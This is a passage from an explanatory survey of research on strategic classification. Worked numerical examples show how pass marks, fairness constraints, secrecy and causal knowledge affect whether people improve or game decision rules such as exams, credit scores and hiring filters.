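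Studying can beat cheating even if the student retains only a little. If a tenth of what she learns carries over to each later round, an hour of studying in the first of seven rounds is worth 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, which is still more than cheating is worth. Harris and colleagues show that, with enough rounds, studying always wins as long as the student retains something. This conclusion is too optimistic, because their model assumes that what she retains never fades and that a grade in the seventh round matters to her as much as a grade today.

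### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its designer keeps the weights on the features fixed and sets a series of pass marks, like those for successive levels of professional certification, whereas Harris and colleagues' designer changes the weights from round to round.

An agent starts on the lowest level with some amount of skill, *x*. In each round she can add a₊ points by real work and a₋ points by faking, and the designer sees only the total, x + a₊ + a₋. She moves up a level if the total reaches the next pass mark, moves down if it falls below the mark for her own level, and otherwise stays where she is. Level *l* pays r(l − 1) per round. By the next round her skill has become

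γ(x + a₊) + δ(l − 1).

Here γ is the share of skill she retains, and δ is a boost she gets for each level above the first, perhaps because better students get more of the teacher's attention. Her patience is β, so a reward one round away is worth β times as much as the same reward now.

Suppose earning a point takes 3 units of effort, faking one takes 1, and an agent who starts with no skill needs 10 points in every round. Ignoring the boost for now, if β is 0.9, faking the points takes 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 units in today's terms. If γ is also 0.9, an honest agent spends 30 units in the first round and then 3 per round to replace the tenth that fades. The later effort is worth 27 units today, for a total of 57. Honest work takes less effort over time, even though it takes three times as much in the first round.

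If γ is 0.5, half of her skill fades between rounds. She then pays 30 at the start and 15 in every later round, or 165 in total, and faking is cheaper. In general, the long-run cost of a real point is (1 − βγ)c₊, which is 0.57 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. Huang and colleagues prove that agents never choose improvement if

(1 − βγ)c₊ > c₋,

whatever the pass marks. The reason is that the part of a real point that survives until the next round can't be worth more than it would cost to earn again then. With costs of 3 and 1, improvement is possible only if βγ is at least two thirds. An agent with a patience of 0.9 would have to retain about 74% of her skill from one round to the next.

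### Pass marks that are too high or too low

Meeting this condition makes improvement possible, but the wrong pass mark can still lead people to game. Take β = γ = 0.9 again, with only two levels, a reward of 3 per round for the upper one, and no boost. The best responses are:

| Pass mark | What agents do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Everyone below the mark earns the missing points |
| 8 | Agents above 5.3 earn them, agents between 5 and 5.3 fake them, and the rest do nothing |
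| 12 | Agents above 9 fake them, and the rest do nothing |

With the mark at 5, an honest agent loses half a point of skill per round and spends 1.5 to replace it, well below the reward of 3. With the mark at 12, she would lose 1.2 points and spend 3.6, so staying honestly isn't worthwhile. An agent with a skill of 11 instead fakes one point in the first round and 2.1 in the second. In the third she would have to fake more than 3 points for the same reward, so she gives up. Building real skill is worthwhile only for someone who expects to need it for a long time, and a mark that is too high gives agents no reason to stay that long.

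A pass mark that is too low can cause gaming when the upper level boosts skill. If δ is 0.5, staying at that level eventually brings an agent's skill to δ/(1 − γ) = 5 without any effort, because at that point the boost replaces what fades. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and an agent with a skill of 3.9 fakes a tenth of a point to get promoted. In the next round her skill is 0.9 × 3.9 + 0.5 = 4.01, so she passes without doing anything, and she continues to pass after that. Improving by a tenth of a point instead would have taken three times as much effort and gained her nothing more.

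### How high can agents climb?

Without the boost, there is a limit to the skill that any series of marks can sustain by honest means. The more skill an agent has, the more of it she loses per round, while each promotion adds the same amount *r* to her reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no design can reach a skill of

r / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)²c₊)

or more. The formula gives only an upper bound, but it suggests that retention matters more than patience. Raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the bound, and raising γ by the same amount quadruples it.

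With the boost, honest effort can take agents as high as the designer likes if two conditions hold. The designer sets each level's mark at the skill which that level sustains by itself, δ(l − 1)/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the marks are 5 for the second level, 10 for the third, 15 for the fourth, and so on. An agent who has honestly reached 5 stays there without further effort. Climbing to 10 costs her 15 once and pays an extra *r* in every round from then on, which is worth 10r today. She climbs if *r* is at least 1.5, and in general the first condition is

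r ≥ (1 − β)c₊δ/(1 − γ).

She could also fake the five points. At the higher level the boost would gradually raise her skill towards 10, so she would have to fake 5 points, then 4.5, then 4.05. That costs about 26 in today's terms, compared with 15 for earning the points. But she might combine faking with later promotions, each of which brings a larger boost. The second condition excludes this by requiring gaming to cost at least as much as the larger of

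(1 + βγ/2)(1 − βγ)c₊ and βγ(1 − β²γ²)c₊.

With the numbers used here, these are about 0.80 and 0.84, so a gaming cost of 1 is high enough. This requirement is stricter than the earlier one of 0.57.

The promise of unlimited progress deserves some caution because it depends on every promotion adding the same boost as the one before. A better class may well help a student learn, but the tenth promotion probably won't help as much as the first.

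### What the simulations found

Huang and colleagues also simulated agents whose starting skills followed the distribution of American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 10. They set both patience and retention to 0.8, so the long-run cost of a real point was 0.36 times its immediate cost. For each pair of costs, they ran a search for the design that best balanced accurate decisions, high skill and low spending on rewards.

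| Cost of improving | Long-run cost of improving | Cost of gaming | Levels in the best design | Reward per level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 6 | 1.80 | improvement |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 7 | 2.51 | improvement |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 2 | 4.48 | improvement |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.63 | gaming |

Gaming had the lower immediate cost in all four cases, but agents chose it only in the case where it was also cheaper in the long run. There, an agent who started with no skill rose to the fifth of eight levels and stayed there without doing any real work.

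In another simulation, gaming took little effort but improvement was still possible in principle. The agent faked her way to the top level in four rounds, then kept dropping a level and faking her way back. Meanwhile, the boost from the high levels raised her skill, until in the ninth round a single honest effort was enough to keep her at the top for good. She improved compared with how she would have done without the rule, although nearly everything she did was fake.

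The designs were fragile when the designer was too optimistic about the agents. Huang and colleagues gave the designer wrong estimates for the first case in the table. Overestimating retention by 10% lost 82% of the design's value and led every agent to game, while underestimating it by 10% lost 0.4%. Overestimating patience by 10% lost 33% of the value, and underestimating the effort real work takes by 30% led 99% of agents to game. Each of the three optimistic errors made the designer set marks for people who were more patient, forgot less or found real work easier than the actual agents did. A designer who is unsure should therefore make cautious assumptions about all three.

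Errors of up to 30% in the boost made no difference, but the boost was only 0.01 per level, far too small to sustain the skill that agents reached. The simulations therefore support the claim that repeated judgement can make honest work the better choice, but they hardly test the claim about unlimited progress. The simulated agents also planned perfectly over an endless future. A student who expects to leave after the next exam is closer to the situation in the last round of the classroom example, where cheating was again the best choice.

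## Why can one rule lead some people to improve and others to game?

In the promotion example with a pass mark of 8, agents differed only in their starting skill, yet some earned their missing points, others faked them and the rest did nothing. Real applicants also differ in what each action costs them and in what they know about the rule, and any of these differences can decide whether someone improves or games the rule.

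### How far people have to go

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, study a single pass mark when the points an action adds depend partly on luck. Someone below the mark can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Manipulation is easier, but improvement tends to add more points. Anyone who improves also becomes qualified, even if the extra points aren't enough to pass.

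Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 70, and passing is worth 1 to a student. Cheating costs 0.1 and adds anything from 0 to 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Studying costs 0.3 and adds anything from 0 to 20. A student who is *d* points short therefore passes with probability 1 − d/10 by cheating (or 0 if *d* is more than 10) and 1 − d/20 by studying (or 0 if *d* is more than 20). Within those limits, the payoffs after costs are

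cheating: 0.9 − d/10

studying: 0.7 − d/20.

Cheating is better than doing nothing if the student is less than 9 points short, and studying is better than doing nothing if she is less than 14 short. Cheating and studying have equal payoffs when she is 4 points short. So students who start between 66 and 70 cheat, those between 56 and 66 study, and those below 56 do nothing.

| Starting score | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from studying | Best response |
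|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | cheat |
| 62 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | study |
| 54 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | do nothing |

A student with a score of 68 needs only two more points to pass, and cheating will probably get her those points. Studying instead would raise her chance of passing by 10 percentage points, but it takes 0.2 more effort. If her score were 62, studying would triple her chance of passing compared with cheating.

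Cheating has a lower average cost per point than studying, at 0.02 compared with 0.03. If each method had a constant cost per point, nobody would study. Some students study in this model because each can act only once and cheating adds at most 10 points. If the student at 62 could cheat twice, she would pass with probability 0.68 at a cost of 0.2, giving her a payoff of 0.48 compared with 0.3 from studying. The model therefore suits one-time cheating, such as forging a certificate, better than a trick that people can repeat.

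The ranges also depend on the burden of studying, which might be 0.5 for a student with an evening job. She would study only if she started between 60 and 62, and cheat from 62 up. If she starts at 63, she cheats, while a classmate with the same score and more free time studies. If the burden is 0.55 or more, nobody studies.

Other numbers can produce two separate groups of cheats. Suppose cheating still lowers a student's payoff by 0.1 but adds between 0 and 20 points, while studying lowers it by 0.4 and adds between 10 and 20. Students from 56 to 64 study. Those from 64 to 70 cheat because they need little help, and those from 52 to 56 cheat because they will probably fail either way and cheating lowers their payoff less.

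In every pattern that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find, the people just below the mark manipulate. The researchers suggest a parallel with reports that students who cheat tend to have higher grades, but they cite a web page of cheating statistics, which is weak support.

### Moving the pass mark

The boundaries between the ranges are fixed distances from the pass mark, so the ranges move with it but stay the same width. If the mark rises from 70 to 80, students from 66 to 76 study and those from 76 to 80 cheat. A student at 68 cheats when the mark is 70, studies when it is 75 and gives up when it is 85.

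A firm that anticipates this can choose a better mark. Suppose 100 qualified applicants start at 71 and 200 unqualified ones start at 68, with the costs and effects from the exam example. The firm gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 from each unqualified one. Based on these starting scores, a mark of 70 separates the groups perfectly, but the unqualified applicants respond by cheating. The firm then accepts 160 of them along with the 100 qualified applicants, and loses 60 overall. If it raises the mark to 73, the unqualified applicants are five points short, so they study instead. All 200 become qualified and 150 pass. The 100 applicants who were already qualified now have to cheat to get in, and 80 succeed, so the firm gains 230 overall.

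Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a similar result under several assumptions about how scores are distributed and how well each action works. When improving is not too difficult, a firm that anticipates how people will respond sets a higher pass mark than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then get in by manipulation, and more people get in by improving. The number of already qualified people who get in by manipulation also rises, which doesn't harm the firm but burdens those people. In the example, 20 qualified people cheat and are still rejected, and another 50 people are rejected after becoming qualified.

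The result can reverse when some assumptions fail. If most applicants are unqualified, the firm may try to keep out manipulators by raising the mark so high that fewer unqualified people find it worthwhile to improve. If most are qualified, it may keep the mark low enough that more unqualified people get in by manipulation than if the firm ignored how applicants respond to the rule.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also simulated borrowers using FICO credit-score statistics for four American racial groups, whose repayment rates ranged from 34% for African Americans to 80% for Asian Americans. Manipulation represented tricks such as paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account, and improvement represented steps such as repaying a loan designed to build credit. A lender that anticipated how borrowers would respond to its rule got more improvement from unqualified borrowers than one that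 didn't, and usually less manipulation. In simulations where both groups started out mostly unqualified, African American borrowers improved more than white borrowers did, because more of them started too far below the lender's cutoff to reach it by manipulation.

The size of these effects is not very informative, because improvement raises scores far more in the simulation than it appears to for real borrowers. The evidence that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite suggests that improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, and 85 points is about 15% of the FICO range of 300 to 850. In the simulation, scores run from 0 to 1 and improvement always adds at least 0.45. This large increase helps explain why nearly everyone ended up qualified in some of the results.

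### When a fairness constraint lowers the mark

Some lenders and employers want their decisions to meet a standard of fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires them to accept the same share of each group, while equality of opportunity requires them to accept the same share of each group's qualified members. A firm that can set a different cutoff for each group usually meets either standard by lowering the cutoff for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the advantaged one.

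Suppose many members of the disadvantaged group start at 64. With a mark of 70, they study, and 70% of them pass. If the firm lowers their mark to 67, they are only three points short, so they cheat, and again 70% pass. The firm accepts as many people from the group as before, but none of them has improved. The group's members are better off in the short run, with a payoff of 0.6 instead of 0.4. Whether they stay better off depends on things the model leaves out, such as what happens to someone who gets a loan and can't repay it.

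Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that fairness constraints can reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group in this way and increase it in the advantaged group, even when both groups face the same costs. They assume the marks start low enough that raising them would produce more improvement. When people are further below the mark, lowering it can help. For example, a student at 52 gives up when the mark is 70 but studies when it is 65.

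In the FICO simulations, both standards reduced improvement among African American borrowers when the lender ignored how people would respond. This lender also missed its fairness goal because it had calculated acceptance rates from old scores. A lender that anticipated responses could reach demographic parity by lowering the mark only a little, because improvement closed much of the gap in acceptance rates. When improvement was too demanding for anyone to choose, the same lender had to change the marks much more.

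### When gaming costs some people more

A different problem arises when raising a score is harder for some people than for others and the firm has to use one mark for everybody. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) consider two groups of people who can game but can't improve. Their main example is preparation for the SAT, an American college admissions test, which they treat as raising scores without making anyone better prepared for college. Richer families can pay for more of it, and a poor family has to give up more to pay the same price.

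Suppose the qualified people are those whose scores start at 70 or above, and passing is worth 1. Adding a point costs 0.1 in the advantaged group and 0.2 in the disadvantaged group, so people will raise their scores by up to 10 points in the first group and up to 5 in the second. The right passing mark would be 80 for the advantaged group and 75 for the disadvantaged group. If the firm sets a single mark of 77, it accepts unqualified members of the advantaged group who start between 67 and 70, and rejects qualified members of the disadvantaged group who start between 70 and 72.

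Any mark from 75 to 80 produces only these two kinds of mistake, and any mark outside that range is worse. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, a firm that minimises its errors wrongly accepts people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects people only from the group with higher costs. If the groups are equally large and their scores are evenly spread, every mark from 75 to 80 gives the same total number of mistakes, so a firm that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the mark that wrongly rejects the fewest people from the disadvantaged group.

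Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the firm. Say the firm starts with a mark of 75 and then pays half of the group's costs. Both groups now pay 0.1 per point, so the firm can raise the mark to 80 and judge everyone correctly. A member of the disadvantaged group who starts at 74 used to pay 0.2 for one point and now pays 0.6 for six, even with the subsidy. Someone who starts at 70 pays 1 either way, and nobody in the group pays less than before. In the advantaged group, people who start between 65 and 70 lose their places, and those between 70 and 80 pay more to keep theirs.

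In a worked example from Hu and colleagues, the firm's best policy is to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs. The subsidy then leads it to raise the mark so much that it rejects some qualified members of the group whom it would have accepted without a subsidy. Hu and colleagues point out that a firm can avoid this harm by promising to classify people as it did before the subsidy.

Hu and colleagues don't cover improvement in their theorems, but they suspect that unequal access to it could be even more troubling than unequal access to gaming. If only one group can improve, its members really become better qualified, and the firm's records then appear to justify accepting more of them.

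### When people are unsure what will work

People can also respond differently because they know different things. Efthymiou and colleagues study an agent who has only estimates of the rule's weights, or of how strongly each feature affects the others. She knows how many points she needs and wants to be reasonably sure of getting them with as little effort as possible.

Take a customer of the health insurer from the earlier example, who must lower her cholesterol by one unit and wants to be 95% sure of doing so. A unit of effort on medication lowers it by exactly 0.8. A unit of effort on diet lowers it by 1 on average, but she doesn't know how well diet works for her, and her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution, she can be 95% sure of a reduction of only

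1 − 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 0.51

per unit of diet. Medication alone would take 1.25 units of effort and diet alone nearly 2. If she has to choose one, she chooses medication, although diet does more on average. Someone who was content with an even chance would need just 1 unit of diet, and would choose that.

Uncertainty also leads people to spread their effort. Suppose exercise is as effective as diet, its effect is equally uncertain, and the two uncertainties are independent. She needs about 1.97 units of effort if she relies on either one alone, but only about 1.54 in total if she splits her effort evenly, because one may work well when the other doesn't. If she knew exactly how well each worked, and each extra unit of effort were as hard as the last, she would gain nothing by splitting.

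If she is uncertain enough about how much dieting helps, she can never be 95% sure of success by diet alone, however much she diets. With a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, dieting ten times as much would multiply both the expected benefit and the uncertainty by ten.

A designer therefore has a reason to make the benefits of real effort clear.

Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate this with heart disease. They suppose that a doctor wants patients to change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking, but judges them only on diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. If a patient knows the doctor's rule uses only blood pressure, for each unit of effort she puts into treating it directly, she also puts 0.84 units into diet, 0.82 into exercise, 0.86 into smoking less and 0.62 into drinking less.

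As patients become less sure how the doctor weighs the four conditions, they shift towards direct treatment. Diet affects all four, so its total effect on the score depends on several weights the patient doesn't know, while the effect of treating one condition depends on only one weight. The exact figures deserve little trust because they come from a survey that asked experts how strongly they agreed that each link was causal. Efthymiou and colleagues use the level of agreement as the size of the effect, but an expert can be certain that a cause is real and still think its effect is small.

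Even working out the best response can be hard. If the agent is unsure only about the rule, or only about how the features affect one another, standard methods find the best response efficiently. If she is unsure about both, the problem becomes non-convex, so those methods can settle on a plan that beats similar plans but is worse than a very different one. Real people make mistakes with much simpler rules, so predictions that assume agents solve this problem perfectly are probably not very reliable.

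Designing a rule that encourages several features at once is also a hard problem. Efthymiou and colleagues suggest limiting how much the undesirable features can contribute to the score. This is easier to compute, but it doesn't guarantee that most of people's effort will go into the desirable features.

### Does secrecy reduce gaming or improvement?

Keeping a rule secret may not prevent gaming, because people will guess the rule and then game their guess, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They study a firm that designs its rule as if people will know it, but then keeps it secret. They call the resulting increase in errors the *price of opacity*.

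People who have to guess a rule can fail even when their guess is nearly right. The software company's 1,000 applicants lose 0.1 for each point they fake. When they all know that the pass mark is 80, the 300 skilled ones, who start at 70 or above, pass. If the company hides the mark and applicants believe it is 78, those who start between 68 and 78 raise their scores to 78 and fail. Those between 78 and 80 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The two-point mistake keeps 100 skilled applicants from getting interviews.

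If applicants believe the mark is 82, the damage is smaller. Those who start between 70 and 72 decide that passing isn't worth it and give up, so 20 skilled applicants lose out. Those who start between 80 and 82 raise their scores when they didn't need to.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. They simulated applicants who tried to work out the rule from a sample of other people's features and results. Secrecy increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 even when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. With small samples, the secret rule rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have accepted. "Creditworthy" here means having a good Prosper risk score, so the test doesn't show who would have repaid.

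The errors fell most heavily on people with few connections. In one case, a user would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. Most of her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was rejected. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people learn mainly from others like themselves, and links unequal access to examples with unfair results between groups.

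Secrecy can sometimes reduce the firm's errors, because people's mistakes happen to cancel the firm's. But it can also hurt a firm that keeps updating its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can then multiply the guaranteed upper limit on the firm's mistakes, by a factor that can grow as people give more weight to old rules.

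Ghalme and colleagues assume a fixed target, so their results are about accuracy and can't show how secrecy affects improvement. In the exam example, secrecy can encourage or discourage studying. A student at 68 cheats if she knows that the pass mark is 70. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 70 or 76, cheating is worth 0.4 to her and studying 0.45, so she studies. A student at 60 studies if she knows that the pass mark is 70. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 70 or 84, studying gives her only a 25% chance of passing, which doesn't justify the effort of 0.3, so she gives up.

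*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces an argument for one kind of secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep the content of civil service exams hidden so that candidates would have to study every part of the subject. Suppose an exam covers either mathematics or history, and a student has 10 hours to prepare. Each hour of study adds 1.2 points in mathematics or 1 in history. If the teacher announces the topic, the student spends all 10 hours on it. If the teacher will toss a coin, a student who cares only about his average score still spends every hour on mathematics, for an average of 6 points. But a student who dislikes risk will want to avoid a zero. If the value he places on a score is its square root, he spends about 5.5 hours on mathematics and 4.5 on history.

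Ederer and colleagues study a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier for him, while his employer doesn't. They compare contracts that fix the reward for each task with contracts that leave to chance which task will earn more. The random contract encourages more balanced effort but exposes the worker to risk, which the employer must pay him to bear. The random contract can be better if the worker dislikes risk enough and the employer needs both tasks done. A fixed contract is always better if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if he doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer doesn't value balance much.

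The worker in this model knows both possible reward schemes and the odds of each, and Bentham's candidates would know the subject they had to study, so none of them has to guess whether real work counts. A loan applicant facing a secret credit score often has to guess, and she may not find out that repaying a debt would have helped her more than opening a new card.

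## Does encouraging improvement require knowing what causes what?

In the examples so far, the designer has nearly always known which actions help. The teacher knows that studying builds ability, and the lender knows which changes make a borrower more likely to repay. Recent research often starts from the same assumption. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies lenders that advise applicants on how to get a higher score. Its algorithm repeatedly predicts how applicants will change and how that will affect repayment, then fits a new rule to the predictions. The resulting rules give people less reason to game, but someone has to supply the causal effects before the algorithm can run.

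The software company may not know whether open-source work builds skill or skill leads people to do open-source work, because its records are consistent with both. Miller and colleagues proved that any method that could always turn such records into a rule that makes applicants better engineers would also reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

### One link at a time

The hypothetical method is given the cost function and the joint distribution of the features and the target, which is what unlimited past records would show. It must return a rule for which I(f) is above zero, or correctly report that no such rule exists. Agents don't have to respond perfectly, but they must get at least some fixed fraction of the best possible payoff.

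An invented example shows why this is so hard. Suppose the company knows whether each past applicant had many contributions or few, and whether they were skilled. Of these applicants, 40% had many contributions and were skilled, 40% had few and were unskilled, 10% had many but were unskilled, and 10% had few but were skilled. The company wants a rule that raises skill when applicants can change their contributions without effort but can't directly change anything else.

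If contributions build skill, the company can accept everyone who has many. All applicants will then make many contributions, and the share with the skill will rise from 50% to 80%. If skill leads to contributions, applicants will respond to the same rule in the same way, but nobody's skill will change. No other rule would work either, so the method has to report failure. The company can therefore tell which one causes the other by whether the method returns a rule or reports failure.

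But the records and the costs are identical in the two cases. A method that receives only these inputs must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one of them. So no method can always succeed without some further source of causal knowledge.

Theorem 4.1 extends the argument to a graph of any size. It starts from the graph's *skeleton*, which shows which quantities are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. Under standard assumptions, researchers can work out the skeleton from past data. For each link, Miller and colleagues treat one of the two quantities as the target, let agents change the other freely, and make every other change so difficult that no score would justify it. One run of the method then gives the direction of that link. Ten links have up to 1,024 possible combinations of directions, and ten runs would identify the right one.

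Two details complete the proof. First, if the direct arrow runs from skill to contributions, contributions can't affect skill by a longer route in a larger graph, because that would create a loop, which these graphs don't allow. Second, the best number of contributions may depend on a person's original number, which is lost once she changes it. Miller and colleagues therefore add an exact copy of the original number as an extra feature that is too hard for anyone to change. The rule can then set a different goal for each person and give a score of 1 to anyone who reaches their goal and 0 to everyone else.

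The theorem also assumes that, for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. The change may depend on a person's observed features. Miller and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in a large class of models, in which each quantity is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise.

The assumption can fail. Their counterexample is Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. Let X be hours spent on a course, and suppose that each hour adds a point of skill for half the applicants and takes one away from the other half, and that the applicants' features don't show who is in which half. If everyone takes 10 hours, half gain 10 points and half lose 10, so the average stays the same. The course affects skill, but no rule can use it to raise the average, and the method would report failure just as it would if skill affected hours instead. If the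 assumption holds for only some of the links, the theorem still applies to those.

### Costs that rise with qualification

Some researchers assume that actions cost more when they make people more qualified. Miller and colleagues call such a cost function *outcome-monotonic*. An action is free exactly when it does not raise the expected target, and of any two actions, the one that raises the target more costs more. For the software company, padding would be free, and a course that taught more would always cost more than one that taught less.

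Building such a cost function from data also requires causal knowledge, and the proof is similar. For a single link, suppose applicants can change only their contributions, and skill is the target. If skill leads to contributions, no change in contributions raises skill, so the correct cost function is zero everywhere. If contributions build skill, the correct function must give some change a positive cost. Anyone who could always produce the correct function could therefore find the direction of every causal link, again by requesting one function per link.

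Even a single function of this kind can contain a lot of causal information. Suppose skill is a weighted sum of some of the applicants' features plus noise, and the company doesn't know which features count. It can look up the cost of raising each feature by one unit and of lowering it by one unit. A feature builds skill if raising it has a cost, reduces skill if lowering it has a cost, and does neither if neither change does. Ten look-ups are enough to sort five features this way.

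A company can measure how much effort actions take without causal knowledge, for example by asking applicants how long they spend on padding and on practice. It needs causal knowledge only to claim that the actions that take more effort also build more skill.

### How far the theorem goes

Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se". The designer in their setting lacks facts, which a faster computer wouldn't supply. A company that had learned from a randomised trial that open-source work builds skill might find a good rule quite easily. By contrast, some of the design problems described earlier are NP-hard, so even a designer who has all the facts can lack the computing time to solve them.

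The theorem is also about a method that works for every cost function, including an artificial one in which people can change only a single feature. A real company faces one set of costs and needs one rule, so it may need to know only a small part of the graph. If practice makes a public record easier to build, the company has to know that practice builds skill, but it can reward the record without knowing what the record itself causes.

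A company could also reward contributions on a hunch, and if the hunch is right, applicants become better engineers. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to methods that always work. But the company wouldn't know the hunch was right unless it measured the rule's effect on skill.

Miller and colleagues proved that a method able to solve every version of the design problem could also find the arrows. A designer with only one version to solve may need to know much less. People sometimes describe the result in stronger terms. Podimata calls designing rules that reward improvement "equivalent to identifying the causal model", and *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* credits Miller and colleagues with showing that it requires learning the causal features.

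### Learning from how applicants respond

The theorem assumes that the company has only old records and a cost function. In practice, the company can also publish a rule and see what happens. Shavit and colleagues list estimating causal effects as one of three possible design goals. Podimata points out that their problem is more tractable than Miller and colleagues' because the company can experiment in this way.

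Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that a designer can learn which features matter just by updating its rule as results come in. Their method has four steps, which the designer repeats:

1. Publish a rule that gives each feature a weight.
2. Let a batch of applicants respond. Each has a limited budget and spends it on the one feature that adds most to the score for its cost.
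3. Record the applicants' new features and, later, their outcomes.
4. Fit new weights to all the results so far by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest total squared error. These weights are the next rule.

Their example is a university that has noticed that successful students had good grades at school and parents who drove an expensive car to the visit day. Only the grades affect success. Suppose everything is measured in points above the average, and each past applicant's car score and later success both equalled her grade score. Weights of 1 on grades and 0 on the car then predict success perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or a half on each, and no amount of data on past applicants can show which weights reflect what causes success.

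Say the university publishes equal weights, and each applicant can afford either 1 more point of grades or 2 more points of car. Better grades would add 0.5 to her score and a better car would add 1, so everyone rents a car. An applicant who started with 3 points on each feature now has 3 for grades and 5 for the car. The rule predicts a success of 4, but she achieves 3. Another, who started with 1 on each, now has 1 and 3, and achieves 1. The new weights therefore have to satisfy

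3w₁ + 5w₂ = 3

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1,

and the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The next applicants face a rule that rewards only grades, so they study, and their success rises by a point. The first batch only wanted higher scores, but by renting cars they showed the university that cars don't matter.

The method can get stuck, because the designer learns only about features that people change. In an example from Bechavod and colleagues, a unit of one feature adds 1 to the target and a unit of another adds 2. All applicants start from zero and can add one unit of either, but not both. If the initial rule favours the first feature, everyone raises it, and the target comes out at 1. Weights of 1 and 0 fit this result, as do 1 and 2, or 1 and 50. A common way to break the tie is to choose the smallest weights, which gives 1 and 0. Applicants then never raise the second feature, although a unit of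 it would add twice as much to the target.

Bechavod and colleagues break the tie the other way, by putting a large weight on any feature that nobody has changed yet. With weights of 1 and 5, for example, the next batch raises the second feature, the target comes out at 2, and the designer learns that the right weights are 1 and 2. With *d* features, applicants will have changed every feature after *d* large enough batches. For a fixed number of batches, quadrupling the number of applicants roughly halves the error in the weights.

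All this depends on the changes being real. If applicants forge their grades instead of studying, their success won't change, and the university may wrongly conclude that grades don't matter. The "gaming" in the paper's title means really changing a feature that has no effect on success, such as by turning up in a better car.

Bechavod and colleagues also assume that changing one feature doesn't change the others, and that nothing outside the measured features affects both the features and the target. The second assumption is hard to accept for university admissions, because a student's family background probably affects her school grades, test scores and college results.

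### Changing the rule at random

In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) allow for hidden causes like family background by using an *instrumental variable*, a standard tool from economics. Harris (2021) explains the tool in a blog post of the same name, using ice cream and sunburn as an example. People who eat more ice cream are more likely to get sunburnt, because sunny weather leads to both. If a researcher gave vouchers for free ice cream to randomly chosen people, the vouchers would change how much ice cream they ate but not the weather. Any difference in sunburn between people with and without vouchers would therefore be due to the ice cream.

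In admissions, the rule itself can do the job of the voucher. It has to meet three conditions:

- It affects applicants' features.
- It affects their outcomes only through those features.
- It has no connection with their backgrounds.

Harris and colleagues assume the first two in their model. The university ensures the third by choosing the weights at random, and it can keep them close to a rule it already considers reasonable.

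It then estimates how much each feature and later college grades change with each weight. Finally, it finds the effects of the features on grades that would make the changes in features account for the changes in grades. Economists call this two-stage least squares.

Suppose the university uses a test score (the SAT) and school grades to predict college grades. In truth, one more point of school grades adds 0.5 to college grades, and the SAT score has no effect. An hour of test drill adds 2 points to the SAT score, and an hour of real study adds 1 point to both the SAT score and school grades. (The scales are invented.) Spending *t* hours on either activity costs ½t², so an applicant spends as many hours on it as the points that one hour adds to her predicted result. Small changes in the weights then have these effects:

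| Change in the rule | SAT score | School grades | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on SAT up by 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| Weight on school grades up by 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.05 |

From the last column alone, the two features look equally useful. But if *s* is the effect of an SAT point and *g* the effect of a point of school grades, the rows give

0.5s + 0.1g = 0.05

0.1s + 0.1g = 0.05.

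Subtracting one from the other gives s = 0, and then g = 0.5. Family background drops out because on average it is the same whichever weights the university drew.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on data about 1,000 real students. They gave the SAT no effect on college grades, and made some applicants disadvantaged in all their scores. Ordinary least squares wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points would raise a student's college grade average by about 0.05. The instrument method converged on the true effects over 5,000 applicants. This shows that the method works if applicants behave as the model assumes, which Harris and colleagues say someone would have to check first. The model requires people to know the rule, respond rationally and have quadratic effort costs, and it requires both the rule and the true effects to be linear.

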